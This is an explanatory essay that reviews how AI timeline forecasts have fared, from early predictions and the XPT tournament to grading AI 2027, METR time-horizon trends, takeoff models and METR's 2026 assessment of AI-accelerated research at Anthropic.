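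Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". His most famous prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article may have misquoted him, since it also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

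I. J. Good, the mathematician who described an intelligence explosion, made three forecasts, each 16 to 24 years ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosive development in science around 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994.

Many of Good's contemporaries were more cautious. In a 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists who answered expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. After about 1973, according to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser also judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, was largely right in 1965 about the limits of the methods then in use.

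### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the common joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They started with 257 predictions collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median answer from a group of experts. Where a forecaster had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

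Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 predictions labeled "expert" (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 labeled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive. They also rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

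The comparison between experts and non-experts is based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on another method, such as a model. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

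Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and calculated the share of each group's predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away. It was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. People who have chosen to work on AGI seem to expect it sooner than others do.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a different problem with the finding about failed predictions. A prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 17 years. Failed predictions are therefore bound to have shorter timelines than average, and their resemblance to the whole collection does not show that newer predictions share their faults.

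The cluster at 16 to 25 years remains, but the sample is too small to say much about it. Even if the 62 "expert" predictions were a random sample, the true share of predictions in that range could easily be anywhere from 22% to 46%, and they were far from random. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer predictions in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. Even in the original data, about two-thirds of predictions fell outside the supposedly universal range.

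A forecast that always puts AGI 20 years away is not always a sign of bad reasoning. If someone thinks that each year brings a 3.4% chance of AGI, whatever has happened before, the chance that it has still not arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median is 20 years away. After a decade without AGI, the median is still 20 years away. Each year without AGI lowers this forecaster's probability that it will arrive by any fixed date, but the forecaster can foresee this. The main objection to such a forecast is that it uses no information about progress in AI.

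### Whether shorter timelines break the pattern

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in recent surveys, whereas it would recede by a year every year if AI were always 20 years away. It fell from 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey, which reduced the wait from 38 years to 24. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey that used a lower standard for HLMI, in which the median answer was an even chance around 2040 to 2050.

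Surveys still put AGI about as far away as earlier forecasts did, however. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a date 24 years away, assuming AGI arrives this century, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. The clearest exceptions are people with much shorter timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

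When timelines are short, the predicted date can also keep moving later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about five years away at the end of 2022, and about five years away again in January 2026. Short timelines are not new, since Minsky supposedly predicted a wait of three to eight years. They have the advantage that we find out sooner whether they were wrong. Forecasters have also now made enough predictions about intermediate steps that we can judge them on more than the arrival of AGI.

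### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), written jointly with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts swap the two numbers, but this matters little for the results because the institute reports the groups separately.

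Which experts took part matters more. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* say that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. The comments also quote the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in the effective altruism movement.

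By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Four of them were about AI's results on tests. For each, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
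| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should have placed 79% of their trust in the experts after the Olympiad result. Treating all four results as independent would raise this to 98%, which is too high because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

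The experts' advantage disappeared across the full set of questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, anyone who forecasts a departure from a trend should have a good reason.

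Participants overestimated some technologies, so a general habit of expecting too little from technology can't explain their errors on AI. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

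The tournament's organizers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. They divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* gives figures for particular months, so its pace can be compared with that of real events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave each prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. They then combined the predictions by category and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

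Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The scenario predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for its leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value only by October. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

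The result for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' original model. But the published graph contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which a strict grader would use.

A note added in July 2026 raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Part of the August increase may come from their decision to drop the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Newer predictions are more relevant to the current pace, but leaving out old misses makes the record a poor guide to how well the authors forecast.

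They acknowledged other failures. In their scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong one.

The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. They published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but many of their choices were matters of judgment. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories in February, they got a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this method worse and used the less flattering figure from averaging over categories. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up research are even less well supported. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected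 that nearly all the data on this point are subjective reports.

The authors presented the scenario as faster than their median expectation, so a pace below 100% does not by itself count against them. A pace of 20% would be more worrying, since even a fast scenario should still be possible. Pace also differs from a standard forecasting score because it compares events with a single path, while a scoring rule requires the probabilities the authors gave to other paths.

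Outside forecasters also did fairly well for 2025, with errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median survey forecasts with results at the end of the year. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and it scored 40.7%. They underestimated its ability to operate a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and to solve hacking challenges (62% forecast, 82% actual). They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the best result was 81%.

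### Questions that events overtook

Forecasts for 2026 did worse. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The review includes forecasts Todd made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

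Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. His forecast was also well above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it might fall back toward the older, slower trend. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points a year will soon be forecasting far too low.

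This review is also partly a self-assessment, since Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But Todd reports personal misses as well as successes, and the review mainly compares published forecasts with measurable results. A forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Underestimates were common before this period too. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. An earlier group seemed to do better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with the milestones reached by 2022, and at first judged their forecast of the overall pace "just right".

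Some forecasters have modestly revised their forecasts in response to these surprises. LEAP asked its panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

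### The mathematics forecasts

The largest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

LEAP's median expert was more optimistic, but still gave AI only a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median rose to 60% by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, the experts were deeply divided about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance of at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

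Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but that formal validation could take several years. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), 28 years earlier than the survey's median forecast.

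In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and its age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close. Todd made a similar assumption about AI, expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new ideas. He estimated a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027.

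Whether a forecast comes true can depend heavily on its resolution criteria, even in mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. The question requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof might not count, although it plainly meets LEAP's standard of substantial assistance.

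This does not justify moving every AGI forecast 28 years earlier. A computer can check a proof line by line, which gives AI developers an unusually clear signal to train on, but few managers, nurses or salespeople work on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Still, many researchers had thought original mathematics would be one of the last abilities AI acquired, and anyone who expected AGI late for that reason should now expect it earlier.

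### Company leaders and skeptics

The heads of AI companies have made some conspicuously bad forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which had resolved by September. Of those five, only one was correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton was also wrong that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

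The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate these people's forecasts are in general. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025, and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate. Altman made much the same prediction for that year, but the Ledger counts it as a miss.

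Amodei's forecast about code came true late, at least within his own company. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months happens in six to 18 months.

Skeptics also make forecasts, though they often phrase them as dismissals. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In Todd's account, neither gave a probability. To allow comparison with numerical forecasts, a confident prediction counts as 90% in the table below and a confident dismissal as 10%. The table lists Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

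| Forecaster and event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 90% (assumed) | No | 0.81 |
| Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | 90% (assumed) | No | 0.81 |
| Schmidt: breakthrough in mathematics | 90% (assumed) | Yes | 0.01 |
| Marcus: same breakthrough | 10% (assumed) | Yes | 0.81 |
| LEAP experts: Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
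| Todd: same | 7% | Yes | 0.86 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: same | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |

The superforecasters did slightly worse than Musk on these questions, but the table is too selective to show who is the better forecaster. It contains a few memorable surprises and leaves out hundreds of unlikely events to which superforecasters correctly gave low probabilities. Still, it shows that a cautious-sounding forecast can be as wrong as a boastful one. People tend to remember Musk's kind of mistake, perhaps because a missed deadline is easier to mock than a low probability.

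A fairer record would include every prediction someone makes. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded all 69 of its year-ahead forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is also self-graded, and it can't show whether the forecasts were overconfident because they didn't include probabilities.

Forecasts about what people will say about AGI can be hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated statements, includes the journalist Kevin Roose's forecast that at least one AI company would claim to have achieved AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's president has since come close to making that claim without formally declaring it, so Roose was either right or very nearly right.

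### Test scores, jobs and output

When forecasters underestimate AI, they mostly underestimate how well it will do on tests. According to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, forecasters in an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

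Hinton's forecast about radiologists has the same weakness, but more severely. It assumed that hospitals would stop needing radiologists once AI could read scans well. Hospitals still needed them in 2021, regardless of how well AI scored on medical images.

AI use and revenue have grown faster than most forecasters expected. The typical LEAP forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

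Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds that they were right. This weakly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades, since many people who expect AGI by 2030 made the same short-term forecast. Economic data will distinguish the two views only if AI's abilities keep improving at the recent rate and employment and output still barely change.

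## From measured trends to claims about superintelligence

Forecasts that superintelligence could arrive by 2028 start from measurements of how well AI does on software tasks. The best known is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But even a very long time horizon is not superintelligence, so forecasters need several further claims to get from one to the other. Measurements now support some of those claims, while others still depend on a model.

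### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It uses the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task in human time, *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number *b* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%.

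GPT-6 Astra's reported horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80% give a *b* of about 0.6. On the same curve, it would have about a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task. These times are how long a person would need, and the AI may finish much sooner.

The human times are less certain than the curve suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the doubling time too.

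METR's curve also assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian (2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. This mildly supports extending the trend from today's much longer horizons, although there are few very long tasks to check it against. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

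### Extending the trend

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If *d* is the doubling time, reaching a horizon of *T* hours takes

d × log₂(T / 27) months

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. The table compares the current pace with the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

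| Horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (October 2028) | 44 months (July 2030) |

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working year by almost two years. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift it by only about four months at the faster pace. The required reliability matters more than that error. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio persists, AI will reach 80% success at each task length about a year after it reaches 50%.

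The faster pace may not last. A post called *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers can increase a small part of their budget very quickly, but not once it has become a large part. The 3.6-month figure shows no slowdown so far.

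Single measurements are a poor guide to the pace of progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. By November METR's highest estimate was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the original forecast looks better than Cotra thought in March.

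### What the curve leaves out

METR's horizon mainly covers software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Those are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train AI. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress might not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

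METR's own experiments support this warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment, which researchers need when deciding what to work on next.

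A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year. Employees deal with changing instructions and colleagues who disagree, and they learn things about their company that nobody has written down. The scale also has no point at which superintelligence begins, because METR measures difficulty by the time people need and can't place a task that no person could complete.

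Forecasters disagree about how long a horizon would be enough to automate programming. When Kokotajlo cut the required horizon by two-thirds in spring 2026, that change alone brought the forecast forward by 1.6 doublings. Lifland and colleagues later called it a "huge" weakness of the method that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### From automated research to an explosion

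Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon usually argue that AI will first take over AI research and then improve itself, rather than extrapolating the time-horizon trend all the way to superintelligence. This argument contains four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI can do AI research with little human help | AI keeps failing at month-long, open-ended research projects while its scores on checkable tasks rise |
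| Automation makes research much faster | AI does most of the work, but capabilities improve at the old rate |
| Returns do not fall too fast | Progress slows even as the amount of AI labor grows |
| Computing power does not become the limit | Companies with far more AI labor, but no more chips for experiments, make little extra progress |

Good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before. But each improvement also gives the company more or better AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the second effect is stronger than the first.

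Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year and *r* is 1.2, the fifth takes about seven and a half months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.8, the fifth takes two years, and progress keeps slowing. Whether there is an intelligence explosion or a slowdown therefore depends on a modest difference in *r*, which is very hard to measure.

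### Three models

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) does not include this feedback. Its lowest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI is the amount a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, around 10²⁴ operations, and its highest is the amount performed over all of evolution, around 10⁴¹. Cotra assigned probabilities to these and several intermediate estimates, then converted them into dates using trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. Those trends are measurable, but the probabilities assigned to estimates that differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude are largely a matter of judgment.

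Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps the computing requirement and adds the feedback from AI gradually taking over the design of chips and algorithms. The model allows for bottlenecks, so automating half of the tasks does not simply double output. Its main result is an estimate of how long it would take to go from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and Davidson's median was about three years. The estimate depends heavily on how much more computation the last tasks need than the first, which no one has measured directly.

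The AI Futures Project's model relies more directly on data about current systems, at least up to the automation of coding. After that, it models improvements in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments. The early stages are easier to check than Cotra's or Davidson's models, but the later stages need similar assumptions about returns and computing power.

Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks independent validation of such influential models and recommend the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models receive. The most detailed outside criticism so far came from a blogger.

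### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One of its main targets was the model's assumption about how time horizons grow. In some runs horizons doubled at a steady rate, and in many others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. An endless series of such doublings takes only

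4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. A model with this assumption will produce an early date almost regardless of how capable today's AI is. titotal argued that the shape of the curve had little justification and that it fitted the earlier data poorly.

Lifland replied that there were good reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. The authors accepted some of titotal's other criticisms and revised the model. They also acknowledged that their published graph had wrongly shown horizons growing faster than in a central run of the model.

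Lifland's argument makes it plausible that the curve will eventually bend upward. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, and the predicted date depends on those assumptions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will exceed an exponential, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. This was one reason they looked for other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding.

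The recent shortening of the doubling time is some evidence for an upward bend, but a single change to a faster rate would explain it about as well.

### How fast research is going at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

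Their main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than the others.

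If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, METR's main estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.7, which is the AI Futures Project's multiplier, and its lower estimate of 1.4 falls to about 1.3. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's adjusted main estimate is well above that range, but the lower one is near the top of it.

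Outsiders can't check why METR gives AI most of the credit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

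In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the speed-up just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, reached different conclusions from those the company published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

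### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has almost doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capabilities depend on the computing power used for training and on better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.

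Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally,

algorithmic progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling progress with the usual computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. Because ideas also get used up faster, Cotra estimates that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, staff gave a similar estimate, a factor of 12 in October.

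The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that employees answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

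Tadepalli at first accepted a calculation like Cotra's but changed position after working out what it implied. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies they were only about 1.3 times as fast.

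The OpenAI figure probably understates the total effect, since GPT-5.2 was already useful and the comparison leaves out its contribution. The figure also comes from a different company. But these differences don't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12, which shows how little is known about how AI use translates into faster research.

Thomas Kwa of METR gives one reason employees might overestimate their gains. If half of a project's time goes to work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding can only double the project's speed. Researchers who produce many times as much code may now be held up by choosing ideas and interpreting results. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling assumptions.

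### Chips, returns and the next year

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew as usual. Tadepalli finds this very unlikely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration but, according to Tadepalli, not faster growth in computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling that computing power halves the labor needed for a given speed-up, from nine times as much to four and a half times as much. In a more detailed model by Greenblatt, doubling it would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

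If extra chips explain much of the acceleration, AI labor alone can't sustain it for long. Companies would have to keep adding chips at an unusual rate, and producing chips takes factories and electricity. A breakdown of Anthropic's computing budget would help a lot in determining how much the extra chips contributed, but nobody outside the company has one. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have helped a little, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

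The public evidence on diminishing returns is just as limited. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year of faster progress shows that returns have not yet fallen enough to cancel the gains, but not whether *r* is above or below 1, because a temporary increase in AI labor would produce a burst of progress in either case.

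The AI Futures Project reached its 2027 forecasts partly by extending several recent trends. Lifland and colleagues found that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 if the trend in research taste continued, and in mid-2028 if the trend in self-reported speed-ups continued. They also ran their full model and kept only the trajectories in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026.

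The February 2027 date deserves less confidence than the others. Because METR's result was so unlikely under the model, the calculation discards nearly all trajectories and relies on a few unusual ones. The forecasters could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong. They also cite a toy model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an explosion, but people disagree about whether it can.

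### From AI research to everything else

Even complete automation of AI research would not necessarily produce an AI that outperforms the best lawyers, surgeons and generals. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often expect the stage between the two to be slow, because AI would need data from fields where results are hard to judge or take years to appear. METR's report concerns only AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. This stage is the least measured in the public evidence.

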